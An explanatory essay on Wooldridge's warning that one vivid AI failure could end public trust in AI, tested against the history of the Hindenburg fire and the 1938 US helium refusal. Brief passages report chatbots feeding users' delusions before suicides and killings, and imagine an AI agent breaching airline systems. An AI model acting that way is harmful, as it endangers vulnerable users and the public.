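# Wooldridge's Hindenburg analogy: what ended passenger airships, and whether one failure could end AI

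## What Wooldridge said and what the comparison claims

The *Hindenburg* was a German passenger airship, more than 800 feet long, that burst into flames while landing in New Jersey in 1937. In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told The Guardian that artificial intelligence could end as the airship did, with people losing interest in the whole technology for good after one disaster in full public view. Other outlets reported the remark within weeks.

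The *Hindenburg* was a rigid airship, meaning that an internal frame held its hull in shape and the gas sat in separate cells inside. (Strictly, Zeppelins are the rigid airships that one German company built.) A lighter-than-air lifting gas holds an airship up, in practice either flammable hydrogen or nonflammable helium. The *Hindenburg* used hydrogen.

Wooldridge has done AI research for more than thirty years and holds Oxford's Ashall professorship in the foundations of AI. He helped to found the study of multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs cooperate or compete. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, gave him its 2025 Michael Faraday Prize for explaining science to the public. He was the first computer scientist to win it, according to a conference biography, Thinking Digital's *Michael Wooldridge*. On 18 February 2026 he gave the prize lecture, titled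 "This is not the AI we were promised" (Royal Society, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, 2026). The Guardian published its interview with him shortly before the lecture.

### The interview, the lecture and the radio programme

Frank Landymore quoted the interview in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He reports Wooldridge saying that the fire ended the world's interest in airships, that the airship was "a dead technology from that point on", and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. Wooldridge called this "the classic technology scenario", in which a very promising technology has been tested less rigorously than one would like and the commercial pressure behind it is "unbearable". Landymore reports two examples of what might go wrong: a deadly software update for self-driving cars, and a bad decision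 by an AI system that brings down a major company.

A third example is an item on Wooldridge's warning that New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, ran on its morning programme on 10 March 2026. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) attributes the argument to the Royal Society lecture, not to the newspaper. It gives as examples a lethal update for autonomous vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. It omits the company collapse, while Landymore's version omits the airline breach.

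It is uncertain how much of this Wooldridge said in the lecture itself. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), a summary his Oxford college published two weeks afterwards, doesn't mention airships or disasters of any kind. It is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission proves little, but only the interview is a secure source for the comparison. According to the summary, Wooldridge stressed that he was not attacking AI. He called systems such as ChatGPT remarkable and "quite marvellously weird", and ended by naming their safe and effective deployment as one of the foremost technological challenges of the time. He admires the technology, and his airship comparison expresses a worry that companies are selling it too fast.

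Landymore also writes about chatbots that feed their users' delusions, and about suicides and killings that followed. He describes the safety flaws of chatbots as Wooldridge's main concern, but the passage on delusions doesn't quote Wooldridge and seems to be Landymore's own. Wooldridge did say on this subject that companies take "a very dangerous path" when they present AI as human.

### Why he expects a failure

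Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. No step checks the text against the facts, so a false sentence comes out as fluently as a true one if it looks enough like the sentences the model learned from. Researchers call wrong or misleading output presented as fact a hallucination.

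According to RNZ, Wooldridge expects trouble because the models learn from probabilities, which makes them liable to swing from high accuracy to complete fabrication. In the lecture, according to Hertford College, he distinguished their pattern matching from what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out an exact and dependable answer to a well-defined problem. According to the Royal Society's abstract, the systems cannot tell what is true, have no sense of the limits of their own knowledge, and are "comically suggestible". Speaking to The Guardian, he contrasted today's chatbots, which give users overconfident answers, with the ship's computer in an early episode of *Star Trek*, which replies that it has "insufficient data".

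This is a fair description of how a language model produces text, though engineers have by now added a good deal around the loop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describe systems that fetch documents before they answer and further training that makes models more factual. In February 2026 they judged that such measures cut the failure rate but could not yet make systems reliable enough for critical uses. They cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked.

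Better models do not obviously resolve Wooldridge's worry, because it depends more on uneven performance than on a high error rate. People will use a system to fly an aircraft or keep a company's accounts only if it is usually right, and when it is nearly always right, they stop checking it. Psychologists and engineers call this habit automation bias.

A mistake by AI software is more likely to lead to disaster when the software can act. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little or no human oversight, while a chatbot only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent's mistake can do harm directly, before anyone has a chance to intervene. An agent with access to an airline's systems is therefore a more plausible source of catastrophe than a chatbot that gets a flight time wrong.

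The self-driving car fits this explanation less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and leaves them out of its account of general-purpose AI. A car's software also learns from data and makes mistakes, but chatbots' tendency to make things up is no reason to expect a deadly update to that software. In Wooldridge's argument, the car and the chatbot are alike in that companies are rushing to release both.

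### The chain of causes

Wooldridge did not set his warning out in steps, and it would be unfair to parse a remark to a newspaper as though it were a theorem. It is a claim about causes all the same, and it needs five links to hold:

1. Commercial pressure brings under-tested products to market.
2. A vivid failure follows.
3. Confidence in the whole technology collapses.
4. The collapse stops the technology's use, its funding or its legal permission.
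5. The technology does not come back.

A Hindenburg moment is a single, highly public failure that causes a whole technology to lose public confidence and not recover. A disaster that kills many people, fills the news for a month and leads to stricter rules does not count if people are still using the technology ten years later.

Many others share Wooldridge's concern about commercial pressure. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues find that investment in what AI can do continues to outpace work on its safety. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, a Noema magazine article that draws on the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as wanting to stop but willing to do so only if everyone else does. This is testimony about competition, and it doesn't show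 that any particular product was released too early.

AI systems fail every day, and most of those failures draw little attention. A vivid failure is sudden, easy to picture, widely seen and clearly caused by the technology. Wooldridge's three examples fit this definition to very different degrees. Cars that all swerved on the same morning, after the same update, would meet every condition. A breach of airline systems would be sudden and would strand or endanger people in front of cameras, but people might blame the airline, or whoever had set the AI to work. The ruined company is the weakest example, because companies fail through a run of decisions, the evidence is in documents, and the directors will give their own account of who was at fault. The harm that chatbots do to troubled users, which Landymore dwells on, may well be graver than a corporate bankruptcy, but it happens in private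 and to one person at a time.

For a Hindenburg moment, confidence in the whole technology has to collapse, and "AI" covers much more than "airship" did. An airship was one kind of vehicle with one job. After a fatal software update, people might well refuse to ride in that company's cars, or in any driverless car. For a Hindenburg moment, they would also have to reject the programs that draft their letters and read their X-rays.

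Wooldridge spoke of "interest" and RNZ of trust, and either word could cover several kinds of public rejection. Public acceptance has three parts that can change separately: opinion, or what people say about a technology; use, or whether they keep using it; and permission, or whether governments, insurers and investors let it continue. A clerk who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may open a chatbot an hour later because it speeds up her work. An airline with full passenger lists may stop flying because no insurer will cover its aircraft. A fall in opinion therefore ends a technology only if use or permission goes too.

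A government could withdraw an airship's permission to fly, and it could order a company to switch off a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. But some AI models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine what a model does. Neither the government nor the model's maker can call back copies that are already on other people's machines.

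The last step in the comparison is that the technology never recovers. In the interview, this rests on the words "from that point on", while RNZ's wording is "permanently". Without permanence the warning would be much milder, since many technologies have had a few bad years.

### A likely failure and a fatal one

Wooldridge seems more certain that a vivid AI failure will happen than that it would end AI. RNZ reports his prediction that one of the failures he describes is going to happen. He is more careful about the aftermath, saying that the failure *could* do permanent damage to trust and that a moment like the *Hindenburg*'s is a "real risk". The only claim he states without hedging is the historical one, that the fire finished the airship.

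A vivid failure can be likely to happen but unlikely to end AI. Let *p* be the probability that the failure happens, and *q* the probability that it ends AI if it happens. The probability of a Hindenburg moment from that failure is *p* × *q*. For the failure to end AI, confidence in the whole technology must collapse, the collapse must stop the technology, and the technology must stay stopped. If each of these steps had a probability of one half, given the one before, *q* would be one in eight. Someone could then be certain that the disaster is coming and still put the chance that AI survives it at seven in eight.

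One could reply on Wooldridge's behalf that AI will have more than one accident. If there were eight vivid failures, each with an independent one-in-eight chance of ending AI, the chance that one of them would do so is about two in three. These figures are invented, and the weak point is the assumption of independence. If the public has shrugged off seven failures, that is some evidence that it will shrug off the eighth. But grievances can also pile up, so that a later accident ends AI when the same accident earlier would not have.

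People who share Wooldridge's expectation of a disaster can disagree with him that it would kill off AI. *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, a March 2026 Futurism article by Tangermann, relays reporting by The Economist that leaders of AI companies fear an accident like Chernobyl, which became nearly synonymous with the failings of nuclear power. As Tangermann tells it, their fear is close to Wooldridge's, that AI would become toxic to the public. But Russell, in Noema, recounts a conversation with the head of an AI company who thought a disaster on that scale would lead governments to bring AI under control. This person expected governments to do nothing about AI until then, and considered that the best case because otherwise they would never step in.

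A milder form of the warning is close to conventional wisdom. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that malfunctions and misuse can erode trust and slow adoption. The Singapore group goes a little further, saying history shows that a few high-profile incidents anywhere in the world can create enough unease to keep everyone from a technology's benefits, but it gives no example. Its claim also involves a few incidents, whereas Wooldridge's requires only one, and it does not say the effect is permanent.

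Most of Wooldridge's support for the analogy, the guesswork in the models and the haste in the companies, gives reasons to expect an accident. It doesn't show how passengers, insurers and parliaments would respond to one. His only evidence for that, in the interview as Landymore reports it, is the airship, which supports his argument only if the fire ended airship travel.

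## The airship business in 1937 and the fire at Lakehurst

In the spring of 1937 only one company flew passengers across an ocean by airship, and it had two ships. The older one, the *Graf Zeppelin*, dated from 1928 and flew mainly between Germany and Brazil. By that May it had made 590 flights and carried 13,110 passengers, according to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA, 2024). The far larger *Hindenburg* had entered service in March 1936. A sister ship, the LZ 130, was under construction at Friedrichshafen, the Zeppelin company's base on Lake Constance.

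The *Hindenburg* made ten round trips between Germany and the United States in 1936, carrying about 1,000 passengers in all. The liner *Queen Mary*, new that spring, could carry twice as many on a single crossing. The airship also made seven round trips to Rio de Janeiro. *The Hindenburg Disaster* (Cartwright, 2025), a World History Encyclopedia article, gives a total of 1,600 passengers for both ocean routes. American investigators later gave 2,798 for the year, a figure that probably includes shorter flights. One such flight was an October cruise over New England for 72 rich and influential guests, whom the company hoped to interest in a joint German-American service.

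An airship passage across the North Atlantic cost $400 one way and $720 return, according to TIME's 1936 report *Transport*. Cartwright points out that $400 would have bought a car, but that first class on the best liners cost more. The airship took about two and a half days, half as long as the fastest liner.

It is harder to establish whether the ship covered its costs. Hugo Eckener, the Zeppelin company's best-known captain and for years its leading figure, thought it could. In *The Airship and Its Place in Modern Transportation*, a paper for American engineers, Eckener (1937) argued that a modern passenger airship was relatively cheap to run, but he was looking for American partners at the time. Cartwright calls the operating costs high and says the *Hindenburg* almost broke even in its first year.

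One of Eckener's colleagues had given up on the idea long before. Alfred Colsman, the Zeppelin company's first general manager, came to regard profitable airship travel as a superstition, as Köster (2008), in *Zeppelin*, a business history of the firm, recounts. A passenger service that the company opened in 1919 had cost it 500,000 gold marks. (Köster suspects that Colsman's doubts were less firm at the time than he later made out.)

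A rough calculation shows how tight the margins were. In 1930 Captain Ernst Lehmann, who later ran the passenger service, set out a plan for a fleet of four or five airships, which TIME reported. He put the cost at $37,000 a trip and expected mail and freight to cover it, so that the fares from 40 passengers paying $715 each would be profit. By 1936 the fare was only $400. The *Hindenburg* had 50 berths in its first season, so a full ship brought in $20,000 in fares. If Lehmann's estimate was roughly right, the ship needed about $17,000 more from mail and freight to break even on each trip.

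The German state also backed the airship business. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, offered 2 million marks towards finishing the *Hindenburg*. Hermann Göring, the air minister, later promised 9 million on condition that a new company take over the flying, and the Deutsche Zeppelin-Reederei opened in March 1935. *Deutsche Zeppelin-Reederei (DZR)*, a page on the history site Airships.net, breaks down the new company's capital of 9.55 million marks. The Zeppelin works held 5.7 million, but paid mostly in airships and put in very little cash. The Air Ministry held 3.45 million through the airline Lufthansa, which put in another 400,000 of its own. Most of the cash was therefore government money, and the government wanted publicity in return. The ships flew with swastikas on their fins and dropped Nazi leaflets over German cities.

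For 1937 the company planned 18 North Atlantic round trips, eight more than the year before. That January Eckener told reporters in New York that he envisaged a service with two German and two American airships, according to Press' *Zeppelins for America* (1937), a New Zealand newspaper item. The business was growing, but it was very small and one government could close it.

### The landing

The *Hindenburg* left Frankfurt on the evening of 3 May 1937 with 36 passengers, half its capacity at the time, though the return flight was fully booked. The crew of 61 included trainees for the LZ 130. The ship was due at the naval air station at Lakehurst, New Jersey, at six in the morning on 6 May, but headwinds delayed it until about four in the afternoon, when thunderstorms were approaching from the west. The station's commander, Charles Rosendahl, recommended waiting, and Captain Max Pruss cruised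 along the coast until the weather improved.

At 6:12 local time, an hour ahead of the standard time used in the official reports, Rosendahl radioed that conditions were suitable. At 7:08 he urged the earliest possible landing. During the approach, the officers found that the ship was tail-heavy. They released hydrogen from the forward cells, dropped 1,100 kilograms of water from the stern, and finally sent six men forward to weigh down the bow. The wind had shifted. Pruss was anxious to land before the weather turned again and made a tight S-shaped turn to face the wind, according to *The Hindenburg Disaster*, Airships.net's account of the accident. At 7:21, with the ship about 200 feet up, the crew dropped two landing ropes. The ground crew connected one to a winch, and the rope pulled tight.

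About four minutes later R. H. Ward, who led one of the landing parties, saw the fabric rippling high on the port side near the tail, as if gas were pushing at it from within. Flames then broke out on top of the hull, just in front of the upper fin and above gas cells 4 and 5 of the ship's sixteen, which were numbered from the stern. Helmut Lau, the helmsman, was in the lower fin. He heard a muffled bang, looked up and saw a bright glow inside cell 4 before the cell disappeared in the heat.

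The fire spread forward from cell to cell. As the stern lost its gas, it sank and the bow tipped upwards, so flames rose through the hull and burst out of the nose. Twelve crewmen were stationed in the bow, and nine died. The American board of inquiry estimated that the main body of the ship hit the ground 32 seconds after the first flame. The estimate appears in *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* (Knight, 1938), a US government document that reprints the American and German reports.

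Survival depended largely on where people were. Most passengers near the promenade windows jumped and lived, while those in the inner cabins generally died. The fire killed 13 passengers, 22 crew and one man on the ground. Of the 97 people aboard, 62 survived, though some accounts mistakenly give 62 as the death toll.

Newsreel crews filmed the burning ship, and their footage made this the most famous airship accident. But their cameras had been pointing at the bow, where the ship was being moored, and nobody is known to have photographed the first flame.

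### What set the hydrogen alight

The American board reported in July 1937 and the German commission in January 1938, according to Daugherty's History.com article. Knight, an official in the US Bureau of Air Commerce, compared their findings and judged them similar. In both accounts, hydrogen leaked from gas cell 4 or 5 and mixed with air under the outer cover, and atmospheric electricity ignited the mixture. Neither body could prove this explanation because the fire had destroyed most of the evidence.

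The evidence for a leak is the rippling fabric and the heavy tail. The Germans suggested that a bracing wire had snapped and torn a gas cell. Eckener, who sat on the German commission, told the American hearings that a sharp turn put great strain on the wires near the fins. The ship's second-in-command, Albert Sammt, testified that the turns had been normal and that the tail was heavy because of the fuel the engines had burned. The American board accepted that there was a leak but offered no opinion on its cause.

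The American and German investigations disagreed about what ignited the fire. An airship flying in thundery air picks up an electric charge, and once the landing ropes touched the wet ground, they connected the ship's metal frame to the earth. The Americans thought the most likely cause was a brush discharge, a faint glow of electricity leaking into the air, also called St. Elmo's fire. The Germans favored a spark inside the ship. They suggested that damp patches on the outer cover kept their charge while the frame lost its own, until the difference was large enough for electricity to jump between them.

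Both explanations had some laboratory support. The German investigators recreated the probable conditions of the landing and ignited hydrogen in many of their trials, according to the commission's *Hindenburg Accident Report*. The US National Bureau of Standards also lit hydrogen with a brush discharge, but only after it strengthened the discharge and slowed the flow of gas. The bureau also tested a piece of landing rope and found that the rope would have drained nine-tenths of the ship's charge in 0.6 to 170 seconds, depending on the humidity.

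This last result leaves part of the delay unexplained, since the fire began about 240 seconds after the ropes came down. Both theories need a grounded frame, so the timing doesn't refute them. In a 2021 television documentary, Konstantinos Giapis, a chemical engineer at Caltech, proposed that the cover and frame had behaved like an array of capacitors, devices that take time to store charge. Nobody at the hearings had seen a glow on the hull, though they probably wouldn't have in daylight. The historian Douglas Robinson later found a witness, Mark Heald, who remembered a dim blue flame flickering along the top of the ship about a minute before the fire.

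Pruss and Rosendahl both came to believe that the fire was sabotage. Rosendahl still considered it possible when the American findings came out, according to Dominion's *Cause of Disaster* (1937), a newspaper report. An enemy of the Nazis would have had a motive, and the glow that Lau saw deep inside cell 4 is compatible with a bomb, but neither inquiry found any trace of one. A 1962 book accused Erich Spehl, a rigger who had died of his burns. TIME reported in 1937 that the American board had rejected sabotage, but the board said only that it had no evidence of it. The German investigators wrote that they had to admit the possibility because they could prove no other cause.

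The NASA engineer Addison Bain more recently proposed that the fire started in the coating on the fabric cover. Cartwright reports that the coating proved highly flammable in tests. Airships.net flatly denies this and adds that many other hydrogen airships had burned. The second point is more persuasive, because hydrogen explains all of the fires, while an unusual coating could explain only the Hindenburg's. In any case, Bain's theory concerns only what caught fire first. Once the cells opened, seven million cubic feet of hydrogen could burn. The ship carried hydrogen only because the United States would not export helium.

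### Earlier losses

The *Hindenburg* fire was far from the deadliest airship accident. TIME calculated later in 1937 that Germany had lost 32 of its 120 Zeppelins to accidents. But until Lakehurst, no paying passenger had died on a commercial Zeppelin, which was the company's great selling point. Other countries had much worse safety records.

| Airship | Date | Lifting gas | Deaths | What the country did next |
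|---|---|---|---|---|
| R38 (built in Britain for the US Navy) | August 1921 | Hydrogen | 44 | Britain halted airship work until 1924; the US Navy bought a Zeppelin |
| *Dixmude* (France) | December 1923 | Hydrogen | About 50 | France gave up large rigid airships |
| R101 (Britain) | October 1930 | Hydrogen | 48 | Britain scrapped its other large airship, R100, and stopped |
| *Akron* (United States) | April 1933 | Helium | 73 | The Navy flew a sister ship, *Macon*, until it crashed in 1935, then built no more |
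| *Hindenburg* (Germany) | May 1937 | Hydrogen | 36 | Work on the LZ 130 continued |

By the time the *Hindenburg* burned, three of these countries had stopped building such ships. Italy had lost interest after its polar airship *Italia* was wrecked on the Arctic ice in 1928. The American position was the least settled. A congressional committee investigated the *Akron* and published its *Airship Investigation* (1934), and in January 1936 another committee, under the engineer William Durand, was still reviewing how the country should design and build airships. The website of *ZRS the Movie*, a documentary about the Navy's airships, reproduces the Durand committee's work in *Durand Committee Reports*.

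This record gives Wooldridge some support. Britain and France each gave up airships after a single terrible accident. The loss of R101 is probably the closest event in airship history to the one he has in mind, at least within one country, although Britain was also short of money in 1931 and had reason to cut an expensive programme. But deaths alone don't predict how a country responded. Sixteen of the R38's dead were Americans, and the US Navy responded by asking for a better airship. The Allies, who controlled what Germany could build after the First World War, then let the Navy order one from the Zeppelin works, as ZRS the Movie's *US Navy and the Hindenburg* relates.

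One public disaster helped establish the airship industry. In 1908 a storm tore the airship LZ 4 from its moorings at Echterdingen, in southern Germany, and destroyed it. The career of its inventor, Count Zeppelin, seemed to be over, but according to Köster, patriotic sympathy brought in enough donations to found the Zeppelin company.

### Was the Hindenburg under-tested?

Wooldridge's first link is that commercial pressure brings an under-tested product to market. R101 was clearly under-tested, but the pressure behind it was political, since the ship was a government project with no customers yet. The British Air Ministry had built it for a route to India, and the air minister, Lord Thomson, wanted to fly there and be back in London for an imperial conference in October 1930. The ship turned out to be too heavy, so that summer its engineers cut it in two and inserted an extra section to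 hold more gas. They tested the altered ship on only one flight, which lasted about 17 hours in calm weather and included no run at full speed. R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October and hit a hillside near Beauvais, in northern France, early the next morning. Thomson was among the dead, and historians still argue over how hard he had pushed.

The *Hindenburg* had crossed the ocean 34 times in 1936 without losing anyone, and its makers had built more than a hundred airships before it. German inspectors examined it again before the 1937 season and renewed its certificate. Everyone in the business, including the inspectors, knew that hydrogen burns, and the company had designed the ship for helium after R101 burned. More test flights would have taught nobody anything new about the danger of the gas, which the owners had decided to accept.

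The Hindenburg received its first certificate on 19 March 1936, only fifteen days after its first flight. The German commission wrote that the certificate followed a large number of test flights, but the ship made just six flights before Goebbels sent it on a propaganda tour of Germany at the end of the month. The American reporter William Shirer wrote in his diary that Eckener had objected strongly because the ship was not fully tested. Lehmann took off anyway, in a gusty wind, and scraped the lower fin along the ground. On the way back from the ship's first voyage to Rio, a gas valve stuck open and two of the four engines broke down. The company overhauled the engines, and none of these problems seems to have contributed to the fire a year later.

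The outer cover is better evidence of too little testing. If the German explanation is right, the fire required a poor electrical connection between the cover and the metal frame, and the experiments that showed this danger came only after the accident. The Zeppelin engineers evidently took it seriously, because on the LZ 130 they added graphite to the coating of the cords that laced the cover to the frame, so that the cords would conduct electricity. More than sixty flights had not revealed the fault, but a laboratory test in 1935 might have. Nobody has proved the German explanation, however, and there is little sign that the testing was inadequate because of a hurry to sell tickets. Commercial pressure is easier to see on the last day, when the ship was more than twelve hours late and had to land, refuel and leave again that night. Even so, Pruss spent three hours waiting for the storm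 to pass.

The *Hindenburg* clearly fits the second link, the vivid failure. Reporters who had come to cover a routine arrival watched it burn, and anyone who saw the pictures could tell that the gas holding the ship up was also destroying it. R101, by contrast, had come down in the dark, and only a burnt frame was left to film by the time the newsreel crews reached it.

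## What stopped passenger airships between 1937 and 1940

When the *Hindenburg* burned, the *Graf Zeppelin* was flying home from Rio de Janeiro with 23 passengers. It landed in Germany within two days and never carried a paying passenger again. Accounts differ on who grounded it. TIME wrote that the German government did, and The Spectator's *The 'Hindenburg'* (1937) named Hitler. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *Disaster Probe to Halt Grafs Flights*, an Associated Press dispatch from Berlin, seems to attribute the decision to Eckener. Both The Spectator and the Associated Press described the grounding as a pause until the Germans knew what had gone wrong.

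The pause became permanent because Eckener had ruled out hydrogen. "Naturally no passenger will set foot in a hydrogen-filled airship again," he said the day after the fire, and he promised to use helium "regardless of cost". Both remarks appear in *German Experts*, a cable report from Berlin in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. Nobody ever tested his forecast about passengers, because his company stopped selling tickets before the public could show whether it would still buy them.

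In the same statement he said that airship construction would continue. The official German news agency promised that the transatlantic service would continue as well, and Göring ordered his officials to speed up work on the LZ 130, the *Hindenburg*'s sister ship. At a mourning ceremony in the great hangar at Friedrichshafen, the company's designer, Ludwig Dürr, read out the names of the dead, then told the staff that they would finish the new ship. The workers pledged 1 per cent of their wages towards it. Newspapers also expected Hitler to appeal for donations, which would have repeated the rescue of 1908.

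Foreign reactions were more mixed. Dennistoun Burney, who had led the company that built Britain's R100, said he would struggle to keep his confidence in airships unless they could stop using hydrogen. The explorer Hubert Wilkins, who had spent a month aboard the *Hindenburg*, said his faith was unshaken, though he wanted engineers to gain experience with smaller ships first. E. F. Spanner, a critic who had predicted the loss of R101, thought the risk to an airship's structure grew with its size. Helium would not remove that risk, as the loss of the helium-filled *Akron* had already shown.

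### Washington agrees to sell

The United States had almost all the world's helium and had restricted its export by law since 1925. It is unclear how far that law explains why the *Hindenburg* used hydrogen, because the Germans may never have asked for an exception. Two days after the fire, American officials said that their government had originally been willing to supply the ship with helium. By their account, reported in the New Zealand Herald's *Use of Helium* (1937), the German designers declined because helium cost more and lifted less, and because they believed that a hydrogen ship was just as safe and could dodge storms more easily. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but *The end of the LZ 127 and commercial airship service*, an encyclopedia text copied to an aviation forum, also finds no record of a German application for an export licence before the accident.

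Congress was considering a change before the fire. The catalogue entry for the House Committee on Military Affairs' *Conservation of Helium Gas* (1937) lists hearings on 20–22 April, two weeks before the *Hindenburg* reached Lakehurst. The fire sped up the process, and by 8 May the Senate's military committee had issued a favourable report on a bill to allow helium exports under certain conditions.

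On 25 May, 19 days after the fire, the secretaries of state, war, the navy, commerce and the interior (Harold Ickes) recommended selling helium for commercial airships flying between the United States and other countries. Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, passed their letter to the House committee and called its proposals "a sound national policy".

The secretaries had considered the military danger. They assumed that an airship would first be filled in the United States. The Army and Navy would then calculate how much helium it needed for topping up abroad, and exports would be limited to that amount so that no foreign country could build up a useful reserve. Because airships lose helium quickly in use, they would soon be unable to fly if relations turned bad and Washington stopped selling. The letter compared the country's role to that of a "filling station"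 and described a good neighbour's duty to share a surplus that could protect passengers' lives.

Thomas Slate, an American inventor of airships, warned the cabinet group that Germany wanted helium for military use and that Eckener was an unwilling tool of the militarists, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Helium from America* (1937). Eckener crossed the Atlantic to answer such fears. He told a Senate subcommittee that Germany would never again need Zeppelins in war, because fighter aeroplanes could shoot them down too easily (summarised in the Evening Post's *Not for Use in War* (1937)). Congress sided with him, and the new law took effect on 1 September 1937. Its title described helium as a resource for national defence and for commercial aeronautics, and these two purposes came into conflict the following spring.

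The fire at first made the American government more permissive, persuading it to help the same company fly again with a safer gas, even though the company operated under a Nazi government.

### Ickes refuses

The plan went well for several months. The National Munitions Control Board, which supervised arms exports, approved the sale in November 1937. In January 1938 TIME reported that Germany's allotment for the year was 17.9 million cubic feet. The LZ 130 needed a little over 7 million to fill it and about 300,000 more to replace losses on each crossing. The allotment was almost exactly enough for the 18 round trips planned to begin in June. A German freighter was about to dock at Houston with 486 empty steel cylinders for the first load.

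This plan differed from the one the secretaries had put to Roosevelt. Their safeguards assumed that the ship would first be filled on American soil, but the LZ 130 was in a German hangar and could not reach America without gas. The full 7 million cubic feet would therefore have to go to Germany before the ship had carried any passengers. That may be one reason the contract was so hard to write.

An official of the munitions board signed an export licence in February for the first 2 million cubic feet. TIME's short report, *The Cabinet*, includes the board's defence that American stores would last for several hundred years and that helium had important medical uses. The two sides still had to agree on a price and a contract, and American officials could not find wording that definitely excluded military use. Dominion's *Export of Helium* (1938) dates the disclosure of this difficulty to 22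 March, ten days after Germany annexed Austria, so it is hard to separate the drafting problem from the political one. TIME directly linked the delay to the annexation that spring, writing that supply had been assured until Hitler absorbed Austria, after which Washington held up the shipment for fear that the gas might be used in a war.

Ickes, who had signed the recommendation a year earlier, now blocked the sale. In mid-April Berlin formally asked what the United States intended to do. On 21 April Ickes announced that the United States would not permit the shipment, because the quantity was of military importance. According to Papers Past's *Gas for Airships*, experts from the State Department, the Army and the Navy had established this. Yet in May the Army's chief of staff, Malin Craig, and the Navy's senior admiral, William Leahy, told Roosevelt that the sale would not give Germany a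 weapon of any military importance. Either the experts disagreed with their chiefs or someone had overstated their findings.

Eckener landed in New York on 7 May, still hoping to cross the Atlantic in the new ship on his seventieth birthday that August. Four days later the White House announced that Roosevelt had no legal power to overrule Ickes, his interior secretary. Papers Past's *Helium Ban*, the fullest newspaper account, reports that the law required unanimous approval from a board of six, and that the other five had voted to sell. TIME reported instead that the munitions board had already approved the export, but that the Interior Department had the final say because helium was a natural resource. In both accounts, Ickes could stop the sale alone. Solicitor General Robert Jackson, the government's senior courtroom lawyer, attended the meeting before the announcement, and *1938 Helium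 Controversy* (2018), a post on a radio hobbyist's blog, reports that he ruled in Ickes's favour.

The statute left Roosevelt "powerless" to overrule Ickes, but he could have pressured or dismissed him, and he did neither. According to the newspaper account, Roosevelt washed his hands of the matter, and informed observers in Washington had no doubt that domestic politics played the main part. Ickes reportedly had ambitions, and a refusal would please voters who disliked Germany. That is gossip about motive, and the annexation of Austria gave Ickes a respectable reason to change his mind. Still, if public feeling influenced the decision, it was feeling about the Nazis, since nobody in these reports argued that passengers had become afraid of airships.

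Eckener called the decision "the death sentence" of commercial airships. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Helium Supplies* (1938) reported from Washington that he could not see how to keep the Zeppelin service running and feared the company would have to dismiss its trained crews. He was lobbying for helium, and he had reason to blame an American official for the end of the business, since its flagship had burned while filled with his own company's hydrogen. But he had treated helium as the condition for carrying on since the day after the fire.

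On 21 May he and the German ambassador saw Roosevelt, and he sailed home saying he was still hopeful, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Helium for Germany* (1938). The White House's ban was to last only until all the members of the board agreed that the sale had no military importance, but they never agreed. The State Department later released 220,000 cubic feet of helium to Poland for a balloon flight into the stratosphere, TIME reported, while still refusing Germany.

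The decision also hurt American airship enthusiasts, who had hoped that a successful season by the LZ 130 would revive interest in building airships in the United States.

### The LZ 130 flies on hydrogen

By then the Zeppelin company had rebuilt its new ship to use helium, which it could not get. Helium has about 92 per cent of hydrogen's lifting power. Because the frame and engines weigh the same with either gas, the entire loss comes out of what the ship can carry. *LZ-130 Graf Zeppelin*, a page on Airships.net, gives the new capacity as 40 passengers, compared with 72 on the *Hindenburg*.

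The engineers also had to offset the weight the ship lost as its engines burned fuel. A hydrogen ship's crew could do this by releasing some hydrogen, but helium was too expensive and scarce for that. The engineers therefore enlarged the engine cars to hold equipment that condensed water from the exhaust, which replaced some of the weight of the burned fuel. On one flight in the autumn of 1938, the ship returned with nine tons of recovered water.

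These changes delayed the LZ 130, which the company had meant to put into service in October 1937. In August 1938, with no prospect of helium, the company filled it with hydrogen. Eckener commanded the first flight on 14 September and named the ship *Graf Zeppelin*, after its retired predecessor. Two weeks later, the crew deliberately flew it into a thunderstorm, with lightning on both sides, while physicists aboard searched for anything that might start a fire. They found nothing, according to *LZ-130*, a history of the ship's flights on the ZRS the Movie website. In November the ship received its certificate of airworthiness, on condition that it carry no paying passengers.

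The ban on passengers is best read as a lasting effect of the *Hindenburg* fire. The ZRS the Movie history instead blames a Nazi government that feared the embarrassment of a second accident. It says the Zeppelin men were convinced that they had solved the problem and were frustrated that they could not sell tickets. The company's publicity photographs of fashionably dressed "passengers" boarding the ship give this account some support. But the history concedes that no official protest is on record, and Eckener had said in public that peacetime airships were finished without helium. The history is also an enthusiasts' account, written by people who doubt that hydrogen was to blame for the *Hindenburg*.

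With no passengers to carry, the LZ 130 was used for propaganda and radio surveillance. In December 1938 it flew over the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region that Germany had just taken, dropping leaflets and playing march music through loudspeakers. It also carried radio technicians along foreign borders. In August 1939 it spent two days off the British coast listening for signals from the new radar stations but did not detect them.

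Eckener had told the senators that Zeppelins had no military future, so these missions give Ickes's suspicions some support in hindsight, but they do not settle the matter in his favour. The ship flew its spying missions with hydrogen, which nobody could withhold from it, and it was available for them because the refusal of helium had left it without commercial work.

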